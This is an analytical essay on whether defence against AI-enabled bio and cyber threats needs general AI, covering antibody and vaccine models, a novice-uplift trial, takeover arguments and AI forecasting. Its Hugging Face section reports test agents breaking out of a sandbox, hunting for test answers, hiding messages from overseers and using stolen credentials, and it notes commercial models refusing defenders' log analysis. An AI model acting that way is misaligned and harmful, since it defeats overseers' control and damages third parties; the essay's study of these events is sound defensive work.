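Once defenders have the genome of a new virus, they need treatments and vaccines. One treatment is an antibody, a protein that attaches to a particular part of the virus and can stop it from entering cells. Researchers used to find antibodies mainly by taking them from people or animals that had been infected or vaccinated, or by searching collections of millions of candidates. Specialised models can now propose new ones. In mid-2025, the company Chai Discovery reported that its model Chai-2 had designed up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs attached to their target, and half of the targets had at least one design that attached. This approach leaves researchers with far fewer candidates to test. But an antibody that attaches to a virus may still fail to stop it, and it may be unsafe or hard to manufacture.

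Viruses also change, and a change that lets a virus avoid existing antibodies is called escape. Every year, experts at the World Health Organization choose the strains for the flu vaccine months before the season starts. VaxSeer, which researchers at MIT described in *Nature Medicine* in August 2025, helps with this choice by predicting the share of infections each strain will cause (s) and how well a candidate vaccine will match that strain (m). The vaccine's score is the sum of s × m over all the strains. For example, if two strains will cause 40% and 60% of infections, a vaccine that matches them at 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.54. One that matches both at 0.6 scores 0.60 and is the better choice.

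The MIT team tested VaxSeer on ten past flu seasons. For one type of flu, its choices scored better than the WHO's in nine of them, and for another type it did as well or better in six. The scores came from laboratory measurements of how well each vaccine matched the strains that later circulated, so they are only a proxy for how many people would have stayed healthy. Flu is also an unusually favourable case because it has decades of data, which an engineered virus would lack. A model called EVEscape offers some hope. In 2023 its developers showed that it could have anticipated many of the covid virus's later mutations using only information available before the pandemic. But it was trained on the virus's natural relatives, and an engineered virus might have relatives that are less useful for training.

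Design did not hold up the covid vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the more than eleven months before American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have saved two days, far fewer than the ten days that better detection gained in the example above.

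AI can shorten the rest of the process indirectly, by identifying candidates that are less likely to fail in a trial. Governments could also test some vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak. Governments would still need factories, volunteers and enough time to notice side effects.

### Where a general model would help

Most of the chain already relies on narrow systems. Screening compares sequences, surveillance sorts reads, and the design models work with proteins. Most tasks that need wider knowledge, such as working out whether an unusual customer runs a real laboratory, leave time for a person to decide. A general model used only for such checks could collect the evidence and leave the decision to the company's staff.

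General models can also choose and combine narrow ones. In the Virtual Lab, which a team from Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described in *Nature* in July 2025, agents running on GPT-4o acted as scientists with different specialities. They chose several specialised protein models, wrote code to connect them, and used them to design 92 small antibodies against the covid virus. People tested the designs, and two looked promising against recent variants. The agents saved the team a lot of planning, but human experts in protein design could have chosen the same tools.

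OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, according to the Hindustan Times article. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein and reduced the cost of ingredients from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. People still had to keep the laboratory running. Because the goal was to improve a single number, a narrow optimiser might also have done well.

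I think narrow systems and human experts come close to meeting the need in screening and detection. A general agent would not make companies screen their orders or cities install samplers in their sewers. The case is less clear for response, because general agents could speed up the research that comes before a trial, and even a week matters after a deadly outbreak. Pachocki's argument is stronger there, though even a very capable agent would have to wait for the trial's results.

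Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University favours a mix of defences that doesn't depend much on AI. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on new American rules for synthetic DNA, quotes her view that DNA screening is only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would also help against natural pandemics.

### Narrow models can help attackers too

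A narrow biological model may be unable to plan or deceive, but people can misuse it. The tools in the Microsoft study had no harmful goals, yet they exposed a weakness in screening. Models of viral escape can also be misused, because knowledge of how a virus might evade immunity is useful to both defenders and attackers.

These models are also becoming more capable. In a study published in *Science* in August 2026, Evo, a family of narrow AI models trained on genomes, designed the complete genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria and might lead to new treatments for infections. Restricting a model to biology limits the kinds of harm it can do, but the remaining kinds include some of the worst, so narrow AI cannot be assumed to be harmless.

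General models raise a different concern. The people best able to use a specialised design tool are the few who are already experts, whereas a chatbot might help many more people who lack the skills to carry out an attack. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This result does not establish whether answers to written questions help someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

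### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly students, and gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that used safe materials to represent the process of producing a virus. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

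Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

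The trial is evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but not against a moderate one. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. On the other hand, a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks, and could get more out of the models than a student with four hours of training.

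Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what to do with your hands. Those with AI lost some confidence in it over the weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. That is less reassuring than a lack of manual skill would be, because newer models can correct bad advice more easily than they can teach someone to handle a pipette.

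AI helped much more on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The gap between the two studies suggests that the difficulty of physical work still protected the public in 2025. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with them.

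AI companies have acted more cautiously than the trial alone might justify. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, two weeks before the trial ended, it applied the safeguards it reserves for models with "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May, because it couldn't rule out the danger. These are the companies' assessments of their own products, and in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests by outsiders.

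### Leaving out data and limiting access

Developers can make a biological model less useful to attackers by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so Evo 2 performs poorly on them. It can still help people design viruses that attack harmful bacteria. Excluding dangerous material is easier for a narrow model, whose training data is a list of genomes, than for a general one that learns from much of the internet.

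It may be possible to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of general models too. *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 study by researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' performance on unrelated tasks didn't suffer, and the gaps in their knowledge remained after 10,000 steps of further training on the missing kind of text. But a model could still use such information if someone supplied it, and a much larger model might work out some of what it had never read.

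Excluding human viruses from training data hinders defenders, because a model trained without them can't predict how one will escape a vaccine. VaxSeer would be impossible under the rule that Evo's developers followed. For models like VaxSeer, managed access makes more sense, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, checks who the users are, and records what they do. Wittmann and colleagues used a version of this for their study, since publishing everything would have helped attackers as well as screening companies. An independent biosecurity organisation, IBBIS, holds the sensitive data and methods and decides who may see them.

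Managed access suits defensive biology fairly well, because most of the people who need a model of viral escape work at known laboratories, companies and health agencies. It is less fair to small laboratories in poor countries, which may struggle to prove they are legitimate. It also fails once another developer releases a model of similar ability for anyone to download. DNA screening doesn't have this weakness, because a DNA synthesis company can check an order without knowing which model, if any, helped design it.

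## Does the breadth of the attack surface mean that defence needs general AI?

A country with excellent tools for finding bugs and screening DNA orders could still lose its power grid because somebody bribed an engineer. The attack surface is the set of all the points at which an attacker could do harm. Its breadth is the basis of the best argument that defence needs general AI:

1. Attackers choose where to strike, so they look for the weakest point.
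2. An attacker with general AI can search every domain for weak points and combine them, for example by talking an employee into revealing a password and using it to reach a water company's pumps.
3. Each narrow tool guards one kind of point, so a collection of them leaves gaps.
4. Only a defender as general as the attacker can find those gaps in time.

Pachocki's case for general defenders needs something like this argument.

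### Can a weak system end the danger?

The best-known claim that weak systems can't protect anyone for long comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky assumed that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), five others could too. He concluded that somebody would have to use an early AGI for a "pivotal" act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one.

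His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it only mildly overstates the power that a real pivotal act would take. He claims that no AI weak enough to be safe could do anything comparable, because if the act were that easy, people could already do it without AI.

A broad attack surface doesn't by itself show that defence needs general AI, because some work is easy to understand but too long for people to finish. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review of Yudkowsky's essay, gives the example of models that investigate software flaws all night. The reviewer could follow everything they do, but could never do as much. Yudkowsky would answer that better software doesn't stop a reckless company from building a dangerous AGI six months later.

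Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replied that no single act has to be pivotal. Well-behaved AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that a rogue system would otherwise exploit to grow. Christiano expects AI to become far more capable than people, and he wasn't defending narrow AI. But narrow tools can make small contributions of this kind, so his reply also helps the case for them.

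Yudkowsky also argued that skills carry over to other tasks. A system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and he thought an AI able to do what safety requires could also do dangerous things. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* disputes this because AI companies spend billions on training for particular tasks, and the trained skills improve much faster than others. Habryka replied in the comments that such training makes a model only slightly better at those tasks than general progress would have. If he is right, a specialised defender may be worse at its own job than a general attacker, which would be a problem for narrow defence even if there were no gaps between the tools.

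Yudkowsky still disagrees with Pachocki, because he thinks an AGI strong enough for a pivotal act would probably kill everyone. MIRI now advocates a treaty to stop the development of such systems. Governments could sign such a treaty without any help from AI. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which lists the premises of a similar case, also allows that a breakthrough in global coordination could change the outcome.

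Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives even less support to the claim that defence needs general AI. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that in many scenarios even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop dangerous ones, because attackers may have the advantage and people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act. Thiessen, in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a house. It can't just wait for attacks, because an attacker might cut off the power, so it would have to monitor and control much of the world outside. Few people would agree to that. If defence does need general AI, people may also have to give it powers that they would have good reason to withhold.

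In a comment on *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Seth Herd recommends Byrnes's discussion of nuclear weapons, which Herd considers the biggest risk. Herd concludes that the only workable long-term strategies are probably a benevolent takeover or keeping AGI from spreading. So some people who take the attacker's advantage most seriously don't think more defenders with general AI would solve the problem.

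### Twenty doors or four walls

Whether a gap is fatal depends on how the defences fit together. Suppose a company has 20 points at which an attacker might get in, each with an independent 1% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If one of the points has a 50% chance of failing instead, the total is

1 − 0.5 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 59%.

Making the other 19 points perfect would lower the overall risk only to 50%, while halving the risk at the weakest point would lower it to 38%. A narrow tool is therefore very valuable at the weakest point and nearly useless anywhere else, so somebody has to know which point that is.

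Now suppose that an attacker has to get through four independent layers, and has a 30% chance at each. The chance of getting through all four is

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%.

Each layer is 30 times as likely to fail as one of the company's good points, but the whole is much safer.

An office network in which any stolen password gives access to everything resembles the 20 points. Boeing's test helicopter is closer to the layers, because hackers who controlled the camera software still had to break through to the flight controls. Defence against an engineered pandemic is also closer to the layers, because an attacker has to get the materials, make something that works, and spread it faster than health agencies can respond.

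A layer can consist of many points. DNA screening is one layer, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Finding one defeats the whole layer and raises the chance of success in the four-layer example from 0.8% to 2.7%. That is a serious loss, but the attacker must still get past the other three layers, whereas in the office network one gap would be enough.

But layers help only if they block the same attack. Secure hospital computers do nothing to stop a disease from spreading. If a pandemic and an attack on the power grid could each cause a catastrophe, a country needs enough layers against both. The breadth argument is right about this, and it gets stronger as the number of separate routes to catastrophe grows.

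AI also makes it cheap to keep trying. An attacker with a 0.8% chance per attempt has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. But suppose that each failure carries a 10% risk that the defender notices and locks the attacker out for good. Then the chance of ever succeeding is

0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.9919 × 0.1) ≈ 7.5%,

even with unlimited attempts. Noticing failed attacks can matter as much as making each attack harder, and a narrow monitoring system may be able to do it.

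All these figures assume that failures are independent. If the company's 20 points run the same software and always fail together, the chance of any failure drops from 18% to 1%, but a failure then lets the attacker through all 20 at once. Correlation between layers only helps the attacker. If the same password opens all four layers, an attacker with a 30% chance of getting it has a 30% chance of getting through them all. If the layers are otherwise independent, a 10% chance of a flaw that opens every layer raises the attacker's chance of getting through from 0.8% to about 11%.

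Using one general model to defend all four layers is risky because a trick that fools it may open them all. A fuzzer, a proof kernel and a human guard are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Narrow tools lose some of this advantage if their makers build them all on the same general model.

### Why attackers can't go anywhere they like

If defenders can block a step that many attacks share, they don't have to foresee every combination of weaknesses that a general attacker could use. Twenty weak points can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, far more than a security team will examine. But an attack that needs three weaknesses fails if the defender removes any one of them, and each extra step gives the defender another chance to notice the attacker.

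DNA synthesis is one such step. Yudkowsky's illustration of how an AGI might kill everyone begins with the AGI ordering DNA over the internet, so even this very general attacker would have to get past screening software, which is a narrow tool. He meant the illustration only as a lower bound on what an AGI could do, and a very capable one might disguise the order or find another route.

Computing hardware is another chokepoint, because only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips and an AI that escapes still needs chips to run on. Yudkowsky thought GPUs were already too widespread for controls on them to help for long. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* answers that the resources needed to train a leading model have grown enormously since then, and that governments could prevent such training for more than two years if they were serious about it. Chip controls are much less useful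 once somebody has published a dangerous model, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

Defenders can also share their work. After OpenAI found flaws in a package service that its agents had exploited, it reported them to the service's maker, JFrog, and helped test the fixes. Other customers can install these fixes without finding the flaws themselves. Removing a whole class of flaw helps even more, for example with a compiler that checks every use of memory or a proof that covers every possible message.

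Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a strategy from such measures in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", with the "d" standing mainly for defence, and proposed speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin put more emphasis on avoiding central control. He wanted many people to be able to protect themselves without trusting one powerful guardian. His approach fits a collection of narrow tools well, but it doesn't show that the collection would cover every kind of attack.

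Whether speeding up both sides is worthwhile depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given effort helps the attacker or the defender more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that this balance can change as both sides invest more. In some cases, extra investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

Bugs provide a simple example. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and the attacker and the defender each have a chance q of finding any given one, independently of each other. The attacker can use only those that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable bugs is

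100q(1 − q).

This is 9 when q is 10%, rises to 25 when q is 50%, and falls to 9 at 90% and 1 at 99%. Better bug-finding tools therefore hurt the defender until q reaches 50% and help after that, even though both sides always have equally good tools.

The benefit depends on people installing the repairs. When q is 99%, a machine that never installs any is exposed to 99 bugs, so a hospital that is slow to update could be worse off than ever while a well-run company becomes very safe. The formula also assumes that nobody writes new bugs, and it has no close equivalent in biology, where a defender can't find and patch every weakness in the human body. Generality wouldn't change these facts, though a general agent might help a hospital test and install its updates sooner.

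### Who caught the Hugging Face agents?

In July 2026, general AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service and went looking for the answers to the test. They found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and used them together with flaws in the company's own systems to run code on 41 of its servers.

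The agents searched widely, shared what they found and combined several weaknesses into one attack, as the breadth argument predicts. OpenAI warns that a defender who assesses each weakness separately may miss such combinations.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a general model used for a narrow task. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that collects signs of unusual activity and uses a language model to separate the real ones from the noise. Several of these signs together revealed the attack. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. AI agents then reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days.

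Commercial models refused to analyse the log for the defenders because it was full of attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open general model, on its own computers. The attackers didn't face this obstacle. A more capable general model would not have helped the defenders if it had also refused.

The defence was far from perfect. The agents moved through several parts of the network over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to have been connected with the test. But the agents weren't trying to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, thought the agent was mapping what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously (Fortune,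 2026). An attacker who wanted to destroy the company's data might have done much more damage in the same time.

OpenAI also had a chance to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the test and saw that the agents were using the package service to leave each other messages, but advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A general model might have explained the danger better, but the narrow tool had detected the activity and people had decided to continue the test. On 19 July, another alert from ordinary monitoring led OpenAI to discover its role in the breach and stop the test.

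OpenAI's defences also had the correlation problem. The package service was supposed to keep agents away from the internet, but the service itself could reach the internet, and many agents shared one credential for it. That credential alone let agents leave each other messages, and once they found flaws in the service, they could also reach the internet through it. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective, so that one failure doesn't expose everything.

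Byrnes's worry about trust hardly applied, because no general agent was defending either company. The incident is good evidence that general models are useful to defenders and that people can use them without giving them much freedom. It is weaker evidence that such restricted use will be enough against an attacker who means harm.

### Attacks nobody has thought of

The breadth argument depends most on the premise that defenders have to foresee new kinds of attack. If they already know every kind, they can build a narrow tool for each, however many there are, which might be expensive but wouldn't require general AI. Narrow tools are likely to fail when the next attack is of a kind that nobody has built a tool for.

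OpenAI's two attempts to contain its agents show when foresight is necessary. On 5 and 6 July, after the agents had crashed the package service, the company blocked the flaws it knew about and withdrew the shared credential from new work. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were leaving messages in the names of folders, which nobody had thought to prevent. The second attempt didn't require anyone to guess what the agents would try next. On 20 July, OpenAI initially cut off all outbound network access for this type of work, and it later removed the package service from it.

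A broad barrier can therefore replace foresight, but only against attacks that have to pass through it. Sequencing everything in a sewage sample can reveal a virus that nobody expected, but not a new kind of cyberattack. Barriers can also block useful work. Some of OpenAI's research needs software packages or web pages, so the company can't permanently cut every agent off from the internet.

If no existing barrier would stop an attack, defenders have to think of it before attackers do, which takes wide knowledge. Narrow tools can't do this, but general AI can do it without being free to act on the real system. Security teams already pay people to attack their systems, and OpenAI plans to have AI agents do this continuously. Such agents can work on an isolated copy of the system, and people can use their findings to build the next barrier. This narrow use of general AI is enough to deal with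 the breadth of the attack surface as long as the defenders' models are about as inventive as the attackers' and people have time to act on the findings.

Yudkowsky expects neither condition to last. If an attacker's AI can invent technologies that no person or confined model would think of, no collection of narrow tools will be ready for them. A general defender might be, although Byrnes gives reasons to doubt that too. Against less capable attackers, speed is the more immediate problem. After OpenAI's repairs of 6 July, its agents took two days to find a new way to pass messages, and the company took another twelve to shut it down.

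## Can forecasting and analysis tools guide decisions about AI?

An early warning gives defenders time to prepare. A government that expects AI systems to run serious cyberattacks within a year can start protecting its hospitals now, while one that expects this in ten years may have better uses for the money. AI has recently come close to the best human forecasters on events a few months away. But decisions about AI often depend on rarer or more distant events, and it is much harder to tell whether anyone forecasts those well.

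### How an AI forecaster works

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Suppose someone asks it whether a country will pass an AI law before June. Several copies of a language model research the question independently. Each chooses its own searches, reads the results, searches again and then estimates a probability. One copy might look up how often such bills pass, and another might find that a committee has postponed its vote.

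A single run of a forecasting model is unreliable, because it can miss an important article or start from the wrong statistic. Averaging the estimates from several runs helps a lot. When Alur and colleagues had another model read all the estimates and pick a final one, it did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. It did better when they told it to find the points of disagreement and search for evidence that would settle them.

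Some systems also split the question into parts. In a trial described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the start-up FutureSearch took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. The estimate was low because a treatment would have to meet several conditions, all of them necessary. It would have to work against hundreds of viruses, pass its trials in time, and be adopted by people who don't much mind a cold. Three steps with chances of 40%, 50% and 35%, for example, would give a combined chance of 7%.

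The last step is calibration. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, so Alur and colleagues use a correction called Platt scaling to push forecasts back towards 0 or 100%. Leaving out a constant, it raises the odds to a power b, which developers choose by looking at past questions:

p′ / (1 − p′) = (p / (1 − p))^b.

If b is 1.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (8 to 1). A forecast of 2% becomes 0.3%, which could be a serious mistake if the event is a disaster and 2% was right.

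Most of these systems are general models put to a narrow use. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that the choice of general model made the biggest difference in the early tournaments. A good scaffold later helped about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Developers have also trained smaller models specifically to forecast. One from the start-up Mantic matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro in an experiment, but it too began as a general language model. Forecasting does not require a general agent, since the system only has to read and then return a number.

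### How AI compares with the best people

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They average this over many questions, and a lower score is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Alur and colleagues' forecasting system scored 0.1076, where lower is better, on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.1110. But many of the answers were already known, and about 1.65% of the search results contained information from after the forecast date. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106. Combining the two gave a better score than either alone, so the system's forecasts contained some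 information that the market price didn't reflect.

ForecastBench now tests AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, which prevents such leaks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least as favourable to the superforecasters 41% of the time, so the result is consistent with equal skill but doesn't prove it.

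The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The institute last collected them from superforecasters in 2024 and extrapolates from them statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with human performance from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human superforecasts, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

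Dominus (2026) objects in *The copier line* that a high score on ForecastBench's prediction-market questions is weak evidence of how well a system would do on a policy question that nobody is betting on. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for these questions, and by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters it had tested had reliably beaten that price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

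Metaculus runs live tournaments in which a team of the best bots faces a team of its top human forecasters, known as Pros. A score below zero means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bots' score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
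| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The spring 2026 result came from 99 questions. According to Metaculus, the Pros did better on 64% of them, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individual results favoured the Pros more clearly, since nine of the ten beat every bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI models using a standard prompt might overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people took third and fourth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. The scoring also rewarded whoever stayed closest to the truth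 for longest, which suits a program that can update its forecasts at any hour.

### Why a track record says little about disasters

Suppose that an event has a true probability q and a forecaster gives it a probability p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

If q is 2%, a forecaster who says 2% scores 0.0196 on average and one who says 0% scores 0.0200, a difference of only 0.0004. The difference between Alur and colleagues' system and the superforecasters was more than eight times as large, and even that could easily have been due to chance.

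For a government, however, the two forecasts are very different. If the event would cause a trillion dollars of damage, a 2% chance means an expected loss of $20 billion, while a 0% chance gives the government no reason to spend anything on prevention. The forecaster who says 0% may also look better for years. If 50 independent events each have a 2% chance, there is a 36% chance that none happens and that forecaster gets a perfect score.

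The logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, infinitely penalizes a forecast of 0% for something that then happens, but it is much less effective at exposing people who exaggerate small risks. In the AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, the second of whom never forecasts below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first scores better would take about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

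The figure of a trillion is so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and one may get easier ones. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. AI could produce that many forecasts cheaply, but few of the questions would resemble the loss of control over a superintelligent system. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting something that has never happened.

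Forecasters also disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such numbers. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a Metaculus product manager, argues that explicit probabilities let people see who is usually right about AI progress. I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the extinction estimates, and the reply is right about nearer events, such as whether a model will pass a particular hacking test by next summer.

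Forecasts of nearer events can still help with distant risks. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, mostly specialists, to find questions that would be settled early and whose answers would be informative about long-run danger from AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance that an AI system will copy itself to outside computers by 2028. If it does, they will raise their estimate of catastrophe to 20%, and if it doesn't, they will lower it to 7.5%. Nobody can check the 10% estimate, but a government can watch for the copying and decide in advance how to respond.

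### Forecasting the effect of a policy

Governments mostly want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy, which is a conditional question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year before the article. Experts at the institute expect AI to improve gradually on these questions and are working on a better test.

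Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose that half of all years are dangerous, and that a government requires licences for powerful models in 80% of dangerous years and 20% of safe ones. Licences reduce the chance of a serious accident from 40% to 30% in a dangerous year, and from 10% to 5% in a safe one. In years with licences, the chance of an accident is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%,

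and in years without them it is

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%.

Licences make accidents less likely in both dangerous and safer years, but they seem to cause accidents because the government tends to require them in years that are already dangerous. In a fair comparison, which uses the same mix of years for both policies, the chance of an accident is 17.5% with licences and 25% without.

An AI forecaster could make this comparison by estimating each combination of circumstances separately. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method also helps only if the factors include the ones that matter.

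Forecasts about AI itself have a poor record. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which may work badly in a field that changes so fast. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster raises all its estimates without working out what else would follow from that assumption.

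### Simulation, monitoring, treaties and negotiation

Policy simulation exists mainly as an experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test AI forecasts of what a decision will cause. Researchers reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effects, then compare them with the forecast. No one can replay real policy decisions this way, and an AI that forecasts well in the game may not do so in real politics. *How AI will reshape government analysis*, a blog post from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, describes AI that predicts policy outcomes for ministers, but only as one possible future.

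British officials have a simpler aid. Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, reports that the Government Office for Science has published five descriptions of how AI might develop. Officials can check whether a policy would still make sense in each, which can reveal a plan that works in only one. The scenarios don't show which future is likely.

Monitoring of technical trends is further along. Epoch AI tracks ForecastBench results, which lets officials follow how quickly AI forecasters improve. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows what a public forecasting service could look like. It puts forecasts from three AI companies, with their reasoning, next to those of experts and the Metaculus community, and records which questions have since resolved. Forethought wants people to speed up tools of this kind, and proposes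 a system that would trace the consequences of each new piece of information through a database and flag any that call for a change of strategy.

An AI inspector of the kind Forethought proposes for treaty verification might read a company's training records and report only whether the company stayed under an agreed limit, which would leak very little other information. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and someone would still have to check that the records are genuine and complete. Forethought also imagines AI that enforces parts of a treaty, which would require much more trust.

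Negotiation tools could use private information in a similar way. Suppose one company would accept a joint pause of up to six months and its rival up to four, and neither wants to reveal its limit. A program could take both limits and report only that a three-month pause is acceptable to both. This takes a few lines of ordinary code. But each company may understate its limit to get a shorter pause, and the program might then wrongly report that no deal is possible. Forethought hopes that AI could also search through many possible agreements with many parties, but warns that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort each other with credible threats.

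### Do officials use these tools?

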